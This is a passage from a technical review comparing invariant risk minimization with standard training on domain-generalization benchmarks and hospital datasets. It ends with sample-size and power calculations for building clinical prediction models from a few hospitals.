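| DomainNet | 5 | 78,000 | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 36.0% |
| Rotated digits | 5 | 9,300 | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 2 | 18,700 | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

With ordinary tuning, the two methods are within 1.3 percentage points of each other everywhere except DomainNet, where IRM is 5.5 points behind.

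For the five natural collections, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz started with a ResNet-50 network already trained on the large ImageNet collection, and randomly cropped, flipped, recoloured and greyed the training images. With this setup, ERM beat the best earlier published results on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, the three natural collections for which they made that comparison. They describe such augmentation as a way of removing features. If colour is the spurious feature, recolouring weakens its link to the label without any information about environments.

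### Many environments with few examples in each

For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets from real applications, most with far more environments. They tuned the penalty weight on a validation set that differed from the training data in a similar way to the test set. The table leaves out the hospital dataset, Camelyon17. The averages in the third column cover training and test environments together.

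| Task | Training environments | Examples per environment (average) | Score | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photos | 243 cameras | 630 | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | 33 laboratory batches | 2,500 | Accuracy | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| Properties of molecules | Over 40,000 molecular scaffolds | 4 | Average precision | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| Land use from satellite images | 11 years, 5 regions | 6,500 per year and region | Accuracy in worst region | 32.3 | 30.0 |
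| Wealth from satellite images | Some of 23 countries, urban and rural | 430 | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Star ratings of product reviews | Thousands of reviewers | 100 to 200 | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Code completion | Over 5,300 code repositories | 18 files | Accuracy on method and class names | 67.9 | 64.3 |

ERM scored higher on all seven tasks, though the difference for wealth is well within the variation between runs. IRM scored higher on an eighth task, detecting toxic comments, where accuracy on the worst demographic group was 66.3% with IRM and 56.0% with ERM. Koh and colleagues attribute this gain to their implementation, which showed the network more comments from the minority group. Group DRO, which directly minimises the loss of the worst group, reached 70.0%.

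### Survey and administrative records

Tabular data are closer to a list of laboratory values. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with at least 1,000 observations. Ten of the tasks have at least two training environments, which IRM needs, and four of these ten are medical. In new environments, the best standard model's accuracy fell by between 1.3 points, when predicting income in a new region, and 34.5 points, when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly.

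IRM and the other robustness methods tended to have a smaller gap in accuracy between familiar and new environments. Gardner and colleagues found that the gap shrank because these methods were less accurate in familiar environments, not because they were more accurate in new ones. A small gap alone doesn't show that a method works well, since random guessing would have no gap. No method consistently beat the standard tools for tabular data, such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

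### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Yoshida and Slavakis wrote in 2025 that IRM's variants often fail to beat well-tuned ERM. They cite DomainBed for this, so the statement adds little independent evidence. In their own comparison on two natural image datasets, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, which is some independent support for the claim.

Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds, using real photographs with a known spurious attribute. Where a strong shared bias gave IRM its lead over ERM, group DRO beat IRM by a further three and five points on the worst group, so the invariance penalty was not the best use of the group labels.

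IRM can outperform ERM even when both start from a pretrained network. It did so in the 2026 experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, which used a pretrained language model and texts with planted shortcuts. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the machine learning researcher Olawale Salaudeen criticises a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance after deployment.

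### Tuning explains the losses better than the ties

Outside Colored MNIST, better tuning is unlikely to reveal a large hidden advantage for IRM. Choosing settings on the test environment helps IRM on Colored MNIST, as the DomainBed table shows, but on the other six collections it widens ERM's lead, raising ERM's average from 69.5% to 70.7% and IRM's from 68.4% to 69.0%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew penalty weights from a wide range, 0.1 to 100,000, though with only 20 trials they may have missed the best combination.

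Poor tuning or optimisation can explain why IRM sometimes does much worse than ERM. With a small enough penalty weight, IRMv1 is almost the same as ERM, so it should rarely do much worse after a thorough search. DomainBed gives both methods the same number of trials, although IRM has two more settings to search. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues reused ERM's values for the settings the two methods share, at least on the camera-trap photos. Many of IRM's large shortfalls also occurred on tasks with many classes (345 in DomainNet, 182 for the camera traps and 1,139 for the cell images). This fits Choe and colleagues' suspicion that the penalty works less well when it sums gradients over many outputs.

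Koh and colleagues suspect a further problem on the camera-trap photos, where half of the cameras supplied no more than 194 images. The usual estimate of the penalty can be too low when it draws examples without replacement from a small environment. Suppose it multiplies the slopes of different images, as the pairing estimator of Ahuja and colleagues does. For an environment with $m$ images, an average slope $\bar g$ and a variance $S^2$ between the images' slopes, the average product over all pairs is

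$$\bar g^2-\frac{S^2}{m-1}.$$

The second term lowers the penalty when slopes vary more between images. With $m=194$, $S^2=1$ and a penalty weight of 1,000, the term lowers the objective by about 5, which is more than most classification losses. Training could then favour erratic predictions over invariant ones. Koh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Covariate shift and changing base rates

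A more basic reason for the ties may be that ERM already has the right target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every DomainBed collection except Colored MNIST, the environment changes which images appear but probably not how each image should be labeled. People label images by looking at them, and they label a dog as a dog in both photos and sketches. This is close to covariate shift, where both methods have the same target.

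This explanation fits DomainBed well, but WILDS and TableShift less so. Many of the labels in those two record a laboratory result, a person's vote or a reviewer's star rating rather than a judgement about the input, and two reviewers can give different ratings to similar praise. Even the camera-trap labels depend partly on the labeller, since some ecologists assign the same animal to a whole burst of photos, including the empty frames.

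In TableShift, changes in the base rate of the outcome matter more. Accuracy falls further when the base rate changes more between training and test environments, with a correlation of 0.71. Gardner and colleagues also found tentative signs that covariate shift, rather than a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs, accounts for much of the remaining loss.

IRM is poorly suited to changing base rates. Suppose a finding is four times as common among positive cases as among negative ones in every environment. If 20% of people are positive, someone with the finding has a 50% chance of being positive. If half of all people are positive, the chance is 80%. The finding is equally informative in both environments, but IRM may treat it as spurious because the probability of a positive label given the finding has changed. Methods that match features across environments separately within each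 class would keep it.

### Too little overlap, or too few environments

IRM can compare environments only where their features overlap. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why a network trained only on photorealistic images should recognise cartoons, and whether any features identify a digit at every rotation. If a network uses texture for photos and outlines for sketches, a single classifier can be optimal for both without using any feature the two styles share.

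Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found evidence of a related failure, in which many methods learned representations that were invariant across the training environments but not in new ones. Errors were higher where this invariance was missing. In other cases, invariance improved in both training and new environments, but the representations of the new environments became less informative.

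The small number of environments is another plausible reason for the ties in DomainBed. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, three training environments can rule out at most two spurious dimensions, and five at most four. Photos, cartoons and sketches probably differ in more ways than that. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure, but they also suggest that the subtle, high-dimensional shifts in DomainBed weaken the conditions under which efficient methods work.

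WILDS shows that having many environments is not enough for IRM to outperform ERM. IRM did worse with 243 cameras and with more than 5,300 code repositories. Extra environments often contain very little data, such as about four molecules per scaffold, so any estimate of an environment's slope is extremely noisy. The cell images have over a thousand examples in each of 33 training batches, but each batch has only one sample per treatment. The land-use data have dozens of year-region combinations with thousands of images in each. IRM trailed ERM by only 2.3 points there, and a shortage of environments or samples is a weak explanation for that gap.

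### Tests that do not reverse the correlation

Even a perfect invariant predictor gains nothing if the spurious correlation still helps in the test environment. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that on many popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. One would expect the opposite if the models relied on harmful spurious correlations. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are misspecified because they lack the harmful shifts in spurious correlations that they are meant to test, and that this explains ERM's lead.

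In Colored MNIST, for example, if colour predicted the label correctly 80% of the time in the test environment, the colour rule would be five points less accurate than in training but still five points more accurate than the shape rule. Models that relied more on colour would therefore do better in both training and test. Koh and colleagues and Gardner and colleagues both selected datasets on which standard models lose accuracy, but such a loss does not mean that the spurious correlation has become harmful.

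According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the non-causal correlations reverse, or become sufficiently weak, in the test environment. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show strong accuracy on the line, meaning a strong correlation between accuracy in familiar and new environments. In TableShift, this correlation is 0.81. But that figure pools 15 tasks of different difficulty, and an easy task tends to be easy in both environments, so it is weak evidence about spurious features within any one task.

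Results also depend on which environments are available for training, and one that reverses the spurious correlation can remove the need for IRM. In DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the environment. When the 10% environment is used for testing, ERM and IRM with ordinary tuning both reach about 10% accuracy. When it is one of the two training environments, colour agrees with only 45% or 50% of the pooled labels, depending on the other environment, and ERM reaches 73%, close to the 75% limit for a model that uses only shape. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a similar effect. Adding another environment with the usual colour relation left accuracy in the worst environment far below the median, while adding one with the reversed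 relation brought the two much closer.

Average scores can also hide harmful correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched benchmark test sets for examples on which accuracy on the line breaks down. They found subsets with a common theme, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Such a search will find some of these examples by chance, so the result depends on the subsets being large and coherent. The finding weakens the claim that natural data contain few harmful correlations, but it does not show that IRM would do better on these subsets.

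The lack of a reversal explains the widest range of ties, because it applies regardless of the number of environments or samples. It does not explain IRM's large losses, which tuning and optimisation more likely caused.

### One sample size per task

These benchmark scores cannot show how much data IRM needs, because each task has a fixed training set. When Ahuja and colleagues varied the size of Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM only above 5,000 images, so the two methods would have tied on a benchmark of that size. PACS and VLCS each have about 6,000 training images, so the methods may tie there because there is no harmful correlation to remove or because there are too few images to remove it. DomainNet has about 390,000 training images, but only about 230 per class in each environment.

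Experiments on the camera-trap data could separate the effect of having too few photos from that of having too few cameras. One experiment would keep the number of cameras fixed and vary the number of photos from each. Another would keep the total number of photos fixed and spread them over 5, 20, 80 or 240 cameras. The test would also need photos in which the usual link between background and animal is reversed, because without them invariant and empirical risk minimization could perform equally at every data size.

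## Studies on hospital data

Equipment, treatment habits and coding rules differ between hospitals, so a model trained on clinical records can learn many spurious features. But these records, like the general benchmarks, rarely contain a known correlation that reverses at a new site, so some researchers have added one to the data.

### Mortality and chest X-rays at new sites

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ERM with IRM and six other methods on two kinds of clinical data. The first was eICU, a database of intensive-care admissions to over 200 American hospitals. A network had to predict death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours of measurements, and each region of the country was one environment. The second was four public chest X-ray collections, each serving as one environment.

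| Environment | Role | Patients or images | Positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | Training | 10,985 patients | 1,036 deaths |
| West | Training | 4,527 patients | 653 deaths |
| Northeast | Training | 2,495 patients | 329 deaths |
| Hospitals with no recorded region | Validation | 1,846 patients | 234 deaths |
| South | Test | 10,827 patients | 1,271 deaths |
| MIMIC-CXR | Training | 249,995 images | 18,400 with pneumonia |
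| CheXpert | Training | 191,229 images | 4,700 with pneumonia |
| Chest-Xray8 | Validation | 112,120 images | 1,400 with pneumonia |
| PadChest | Test | 99,934 images | 4,900 with pneumonia |

For each method, they tried ten random settings and kept the one with the highest AUROC on either held-out data from the training environments or the validation environment. They repeated this procedure five times. The table gives AUROC at the test site. The standard errors of the differences are calculated from the spread over the five repetitions, treated as independent.

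| Task | Settings chosen on | ERM | IRM | IRM minus ERM | Model trained at the test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Training regions | 0.879 | 0.870 | −0.009 ± 0.008 | 0.852 |
| Death in hospital | Validation region | 0.871 | 0.851 | −0.020 ± 0.012 | 0.852 |
| Eight X-ray findings | Training collections | 0.862 | 0.857 | −0.005 ± 0.009 | 0.894 |
| Eight X-ray findings | Validation collection | 0.845 | 0.846 | +0.001 ± 0.008 | 0.894 |
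| Pneumonia only | Training collections | 0.718 | 0.711 | −0.007 ± 0.041 | 0.841 |
| Pneumonia only | Validation collection | 0.697 | 0.693 | −0.004 ± 0.024 | 0.841 |

None of the six differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. In the intensive-care data, ERM did at least as well in the South as a model trained on southern patients, so the distribution shift there was small and the result is weak evidence about IRM. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of the invariance penalty on these data, AUROC in the South fell.

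The X-ray collections differ enough that a pneumonia model trained on the Spanish collection, PadChest, scored 0.12 higher than ERM trained on the American collections. IRM closed none of this gap. One possible reason is that there were only two training collections, which can rule out at most one spurious dimension in the linear theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Another is that the pneumonia rate was 7.4% in one training collection and 2.5% in the other, and IRM can treat genuine signs of disease as spurious when base rates change.

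### A planted copy of the outcome

Zhang and colleagues next gave the intensive-care model an extra input, a copy of the outcome with some entries flipped. In the strongest version, the copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the validation region and 90% in the South. Without this input, ERM scored 0.879 or 0.871, depending on which data were used for tuning.

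| Copy wrong in the training regions | Settings chosen on | ERM | IRM | IRM minus ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | Training regions | 0.305 | 0.347 | +0.042 ± 0.028 |
| 0%, 10%, 20% | Validation region | 0.678 | 0.733 | +0.055 ± 0.040 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | Training regions | 0.694 | 0.704 | +0.010 ± 0.021 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | Validation region | 0.697 | 0.748 | +0.051 ± 0.025 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | Training regions | 0.865 | 0.862 | −0.003 ± 0.008 |
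| 40%, 50%, 60% | Validation region | 0.865 | 0.868 | +0.003 ± 0.009 |

In the strongest version, replacing ERM with IRM adds about 0.05. Choosing the settings on the validation region instead of the training regions adds 0.37 for ERM and 0.39 for IRM, at least seven times as much.

This happens because the copy alone has an AUROC of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 in the three training regions, 0.5 in the validation region and 0.1 in the South. On held-out patients from the training regions, the models that rely most on the copy therefore score best, and the selection procedure picks them whichever method produced them. In the validation region the copy is noise, so models that rely on it score badly and the procedure favours settings and stopping points at which the network makes more use of the real measurements.

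A shortage of data does not explain IRM's low score. Even the smallest training region has enough patients to estimate the copy's error rate with a standard error of at most one percentage point. The regions also differ clearly. If 11.5% of patients die, the risk of death for patients with a positive copy is 100% in one region, 54% in another and 34% in the third. With three environments and one spurious feature, the data also meet the linear threshold.

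The validation region was unusually helpful because Zhang and colleagues designed its correlation to lie between those of the training and test regions. To get similar validation data, a hospital would need to find a site where the shortcut has already weakened. Even with this help, IRM scored 0.733, 0.14 below ERM without the planted input, so deleting a column known to be spurious would work better than using IRM to detect it.

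### Planted shifts in weight and sex

A second experiment altered a real measurement. Zhang and colleagues added noise to each patient's admission weight, with a mean of $+\lambda$ for patients who died and $-\lambda$ for those who survived. In the South, $\lambda$ was $-1$, so the relationship reversed. These are the scores with settings chosen on the training regions:

| $\lambda$ in the training regions | ERM | IRM |
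|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.556 | 0.557 |
| 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.209 | 0.207 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.244 | 0.254 |

Scores rose when the regions differed more, which is consistent with the theorems on diversity, but they rose as much for ERM as for IRM. When settings were chosen on the validation region, the results varied too much to rank the two methods, with standard deviations of up to 0.18 between repetitions.

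In the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues imitated biased sampling by dropping patients so that 80%, 70% and 60% of the remaining men in the three training regions had died, compared with 5%, 10% and 15% of the remaining women. In the South, the figures were 10% of men and 50% of women. To reach 80% in the Midwest, they had to discard roughly 97% of the men who survived, if men there died at about the regional rate. They made similar but milder changes to the X-ray collections.

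IRM did not meaningfully outperform ERM in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where its AUROC ranged from 0.037 below ERM's to 0.006 above it across both datasets and both ways of choosing settings. Including the patient's sex as an input lowered ERM's intensive-care score from 0.766 to 0.652 and IRM's from 0.760 to 0.648. IRM did overcome a shortcut created by selection in Grunenwald and colleagues' text experiments, but those trained only a linear layer on fixed features. Zhang and colleagues trained whole networks, which also had to infer a patient's sex from other measurements when it was not an input.

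### Pathology slides and a study of adversarial training

IRM did worse than ERM on Camelyon17, the WILDS task of identifying tumours in pathology images. Zhang and colleagues, citing the first version of WILDS, report that IRM and the feature-matching method CORAL were both more than 10 percentage points less accurate than ERM. They don't give an uncertainty for these differences.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a chest X-ray study as a test of IRM games, a variant that solves the IRM problem as a game between classifiers from different environments. The study, Ghimire, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Feature Representation to Improve Generalization across Chest X-ray Datasets*, in fact used adversarial training. One network extracts features for diagnosing pneumonia, a second tries to guess from those features which collection an image came from, and the first learns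 to make this guess fail. Ghimire and colleagues trained on three collections at a time and tested on the fourth:

| Test collection | Positive test images | Negative test images | Standard network | Adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1,686 | 13,720 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC | 23,478 | 13,704 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| NIH | 363 | 1,868 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Deccan Hospital, India | 12 | 379 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

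The reported scores have no uncertainty estimates. With 12 positive images, the Deccan score has a standard error of about 0.09 by the usual approximation, so that gain could easily be due to chance. The Stanford gain is too large to come from the choice of test images, though it might change if the model were trained again. Adversarial training also imposes a stricter condition than IRM. About 63% of the MIMIC training images were positive, compared with 11% of the Stanford ones, so any real sign of pneumonia also helps to identify the collection, and adversarial training rewards suppressing it.

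### Recent comparisons in which the baseline matters

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that IRM clearly beat ordinary training. In *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, they trained a transformer on patients' diagnosis, procedure and medication codes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two databases from a hospital in Boston. They also tested transfer between regions in eICU. The baseline was the same transformer without any method for handling distribution shifts.

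| Task | Patients | Difference between training and test | Baseline AUROC | IRM AUROC | Trained on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, MIMIC-III | 6,497 | Public or private insurance | 0.550 | 0.654 | 0.706 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 49,558 | Admission before or after 2017 | 0.591 | 0.624 | 0.689 |
| Readmission, MIMIC-III | 6,497 | Public or private insurance | 0.622 | 0.659 | 0.697 |
| Readmission, MIMIC-IV | 49,558 | Admission before or after 2017 | 0.606 | 0.618 | 0.685 |
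| Readmission, eICU | Not given | Midwest held out | 0.513 | 0.583 | 0.693 |

Each gain is at least four times the standard deviation between runs, but Hu and colleagues do not give the number of deaths or readmissions. However, the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to rare positive cases, rose only from 0.040 to 0.041 for deaths in MIMIC-IV, well within the variation between runs.

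Six other existing methods also beat the baseline at predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, by 8 to 11 points. These methods work in very different ways, so it is more likely that the baseline was weak than that they all found invariant features. The inputs may also matter, because diagnosis and treatment codes partly record how a hospital practises and bills. Zhang and colleagues instead used mostly vital signs and laboratory values, on which ERM transferred between regions without loss of performance.

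Hu and colleagues also varied the amount of training data from 1% to 100% in a drug recommendation task on MIMIC-IV patients. All the methods they compared performed worse when data were scarce, particularly below 10% of the training set.

The choice of baseline can account for most of an apparent gain. In *DISCERN*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict deaths on 18,555 to 21,952 intensive-care stays from eICU, depending on the random seed, and tested them on MIMIC-IV. Their new method, designed to remove the effects of how patients enter a dataset, scored 0.818, compared with 0.782 for ERM with the same architecture. A simpler ERM network scored 0.808, so the new method led it by only 0.010. They did not run IRM on this task, but the related method REx scored 0.804. When they trained on 7,063 to 8,509 stays from MIMIC-IV and tested on eICU, REx scored 0.778 and the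 simpler ERM network 0.783.

Zhu and colleagues included an IRM-style penalty in an experiment on Alzheimer's disease. They trained on 1,264 patients, using three age groups as the environments, and tested on 217 older patients, of whom 48 had Alzheimer's disease and 113 had mild cognitive impairment. The average AUROC over the three diagnoses was 0.728 for IRM and 0.738 for ERM, with standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.004 over three runs. The small test set adds much more uncertainty than these standard deviations reflect. For a different comparison on the same 217 patients, a difference of −0.020 had a 95% interval from −0.063 to 0.022.

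Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, combined adversarial training with an invariance penalty, which penalizes differences between the best classifiers for each hospital. They trained on three hospital systems and tested on a fourth. AUROC was 0.842 with both components, 0.834 without the invariance penalty and 0.819 with ordinary training, so the penalty added 0.008. Zhang and Li don't name the hospitals or report the number of patients, the number of cases or any uncertainties, so this is weak evidence that an invariance penalty helps.

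### Anchor regression in intensive care

The largest study used a different penalty. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, combined nine databases from the United States, Europe and China, with 400,000 patients in total. If database $e$ has $n_e$ observations and the model's average error there is $\bar r_e$, linear anchor regression solves

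$$\min_\beta\;\sum_e\Big[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-x_i^{\mathsf T}\beta)^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Big].$$

At $\gamma=1$ the penalty disappears and the method is ERM with squared loss. Larger values of $\gamma$ penalise a model that predicts too high in one database and too low in another. This penalty measures how the loss changes when a constant is added to all predictions, whereas IRMv1 measures how it changes when they are multiplied by a number.

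An average error is easy to estimate, but it can fail to reveal that a predictor relies on a spurious feature. In Colored MNIST with equally common classes, a predictor that follows colour makes errors that average zero in both training environments, so anchor regression with the environments as anchors would not reject it. Success with anchor regression is therefore not evidence that IRM would succeed.

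Londschien and colleagues predicted laboratory values and organ failure from 100 to 200 variables, using both linear models and boosted decision trees. They set aside three databases as especially dissimilar, including one from a Chinese children's hospital. For the other six, they trained on five and tested on the sixth. When they used boosted trees to predict creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, values of $\gamma$ above 1 lowered the mean squared error by about 1% for four of the nine databases and by about 3% for the children's hospital.

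They also measured these gains by the number of local patients a purely local model needs to match the model trained elsewhere. For some databases, the anchor penalty roughly doubled that number. However, a hospital might not obtain the full gain, because $\gamma$ was difficult to choose. Holding out one training database at a time usually led to a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the three dissimilar databases.

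It is also unclear how much of the gain came from invariance. For some databases, the penalty still helped when the anchors were diagnosis codes, which violate the method's assumptions, or individual patients. In the linear models, increasing ordinary regularisation tenfold reduced the best $\gamma$ about tenfold, so the two penalties may partly have the same effect.

The study also describes how the best use of outside data changes as a hospital collects more patients of its own:

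- With very few local patients, the best model used outside data only.
- With more, it was best to start from the outside model and adjust it to the local patients.
- With a large number, a purely local model was best, and outside data added nothing.

The children's hospital required the fewest local patients of any database, under 100, to match the model trained elsewhere. The value of outside data thus depends on how similar the patients are to the local ones as well as on their number. Londschien and colleagues also cite earlier work on these databases by Burger and colleagues, in which quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

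### Kidney failure with 634 training patients

Knight, Jobe and Duan (2025), in *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models*, used a much smaller dataset and tested a method related to IRM. Their data came from All of Us, an American research programme with over 400,000 participants. After they restricted the data to five states and to patients with poor kidney function and complete records, 634 patients remained for training. Of these, 43 later developed kidney failure: 14 in Pennsylvania, 10 in Massachusetts and 19 in New York.

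Their method, FILM, selects variables in the same spirit as EILLS, the estimator of Fan and colleagues. EILLS compares every subset of variables, which is impossible with the 51 variables here. FILM instead writes each coefficient as $a_jb_j$, where $a_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and indicates how far variable $j$ is included, and minimises

$$\frac1E\sum_e\Big[L^e+\lambda_1\sum_j a_j^2\,(\nabla_jL^e)^2\Big]+\lambda_2\sum_j a_j(1-a_j).$$

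Here $L^e$ is the loss in state $e$ and $\nabla_jL^e$ is its slope with respect to coefficient $j$. The first penalty discourages variables whose coefficients are not optimal in every state, and the second pushes each $a_j$ towards 0 or 1. Each state also has its own intercept, so a difference in base rates alone does not make a variable look spurious.

Knight and colleagues tested the models in two other states. For the last three rows, they added 338 Californian patients to the training data and flipped each patient's outcome with probability one half.

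| Model | Illinois (41 cases, 378 controls) | Texas (16 cases, 256 controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled logistic regression | 0.779 | 0.691 |
| FILM | 0.837 | 0.782 |
| Pooled, with corrupted data | 0.603 | 0.513 |
| FILM, with corrupted data | 0.531 | 0.607 |
| Robust-FILM, with corrupted data | 0.759 | 0.748 |

On the clean data, FILM leads by 0.058 in Illinois and 0.091 in Texas. Knight and colleagues report no uncertainty estimates, but with so few cases, each score has a standard error of about 0.04 in Illinois and 0.07 in Texas. The differences are somewhat more precise because both models score the same patients, but chance could still explain much of them.

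FILM and the pooled model also differ in more than the invariance penalty. Knight and colleagues tuned FILM on Massachusetts as a separate environment but tuned the pooled model by ordinary cross-validation, and in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, tuning data alone made a large difference. FILM also kept only five variables, all medically plausible, such as creatinine and kidney disease due to type 1 diabetes, while the pooled model used ridge regression, which keeps all 51. With 43 cases, a smaller model may predict better even if it ignores the differences between states. A pooled method that also selects variables would have tested this.

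Corrupted data create a risk specific to invariance methods. When the outcomes in one state are random, no variable predicts them as it does in the other states, so FILM can reject the useful variables along with the spurious ones. In simulations where the true coefficients were 2, 3 and 4, a single corrupted environment typically gave FILM an error of 5.385, the same as a model that sets every coefficient to zero. Robust-FILM avoids this by using the median over environments instead of the average, which requires at least three environments, a majority of them with sound data.

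## What follows for a small clinical dataset

Suppose three hospitals each contribute 100 patients and record the same 20 candidate variables. At each hospital, 15 patients have the outcome, so the pooled data have 300 patients and 45 events, about as many as the 43 in the kidney failure study of Knight and colleagues. Because the event rate is 15% at every hospital, identifying the hospital would not by itself help a model predict the outcome, although it helped the pneumonia networks. The model can still rely on a variable whose relation to the outcome differs between hospitals.

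### Too few patients even for ERM

*Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) sets out four calculations and takes the largest result as the minimum sample size. The table applies them to the example, assuming one coefficient per variable and a Cox–Snell $R^2$ of 0.1. Cox–Snell $R^2$ measures how much of the variation in the outcome a model explains, and it cannot exceed 0.57 at a 15% event rate.

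| Aim | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate the overall event rate to within 5 percentage points | 196 |
| Keep the average error in predicted risk to 5 percentage points | 630 |
| Overstate the model's fit by no more than 0.05 | 655 |
| Keep the necessary shrinkage of coefficients to 10% | 1,698 |

The last aim sets the minimum. Overfitted coefficients are too large, and $S$ is the factor that would correct them. For $P$ candidate coefficients, the formula is

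$$n=\frac{P}{(S-1)\,\ln(1-R^2/S)},$$

with $S=0.9$. With 300 patients, $S$ would be about 0.62, and the average error in predicted risk would be about 7.5 percentage points, half the average risk itself. At the recommended standard, 300 patients support three coefficients. A stronger signal helps, but an $R^2$ of 0.25 still requires 615 patients for 20 coefficients. *Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* reports a real shortfall of this kind. With the same $R^2$ and 50 candidate coefficients, the study needed about 1,540 patients and had 500.

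These minimums concern average performance. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) warns that a single dataset of the recommended size can still have an unacceptably low chance of producing a model close to the target. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the size at which 80% of datasets would give an adequate model. For a case with 17 predictors and a 25% event rate, two software packages calculated sample sizes of 1,439 and 1,857 patients. On average, machine-learning models needed five to ten times as much data as logistic regression.

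*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) is the newest guidance and extends such simulations to any modelling method. Researchers simulate thousands of datasets of the planned size and measure how far each resulting model falls short of one trained on unlimited data. Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that current tools do not readily handle patients clustered within hospitals. All these figures also assume that new patients come from the same population as the training data, so meeting them would not guarantee good predictions at a fourth hospital.

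### Three hospitals against the theorems

IRM must also estimate how relationships differ between hospitals. The table compares the example with conditions from the theorems, assuming five of the 20 variables are spurious.

| Condition | Required | Available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, linear IRM bound of Ahuja and colleagues | 20 | 3 | 17 hospitals |
| Patients, same bound with every constant set to 1 and $\epsilon=0.1$ | 432,000 | 300 | Factor of 1,400 |
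| Hospitals, normal model of Rosenfeld and colleagues | 6 | 3 | 3 hospitals |
| Hospitals, selection of whole variables by the method of Fan and colleagues | 2 | 3 | None, if the coefficients differ enough |

The figure of 432,000 patients is too loose an upper bound to guide a study. The shortage of hospitals is more informative, because enrolling more patients at the same three hospitals would not reduce it.

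Selecting whole variables is more promising, and with only 20 of them a computer can check every subset. But checking a subset requires a separate regression at each hospital, and 15 events support very few coefficients. When each environment has little data, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* recommends limiting how many variables a candidate set may contain. It also recommends reporting each variable's probability of being invariant instead of a single answer.

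That caution is consistent with the paper's simulations, which used ten variables and 50 to 500 samples per environment. With few environments, invariant causal prediction usually selected no variables. With 20 environments, most of the invariance methods almost always found the exact set of invariant variables. The simulated outcomes were continuous, which makes the task easier than it would be with 15 events per hospital.

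### A power calculation

The following calculation is an illustration, not a sample-size rule for IRM. Suppose a variable's correlation with the outcome differs by 0.2 between two hospitals. Fisher's transformation, $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, turns an estimated correlation $r$ into a quantity with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. To detect a difference $\Delta z$ at the 5% level with 80% power, each hospital needs

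$$n=2\Big(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\Delta z}\Big)^2+3$$

patients. For weak correlations, $\Delta z$ is close to the difference between the correlations themselves, and the table treats the two as equal. Strong correlations need fewer patients: distinguishing 0.5 from 0.7 takes about 158 per hospital.

| Difference in correlation | Patients per hospital, one variable | Patients per hospital, 20 variables | Power with 100 per hospital, one variable | Power with 100 per hospital, 20 variables |
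|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 101 | 190 | 80% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 395 | 750 | 29% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,990 | 11% | 1% |

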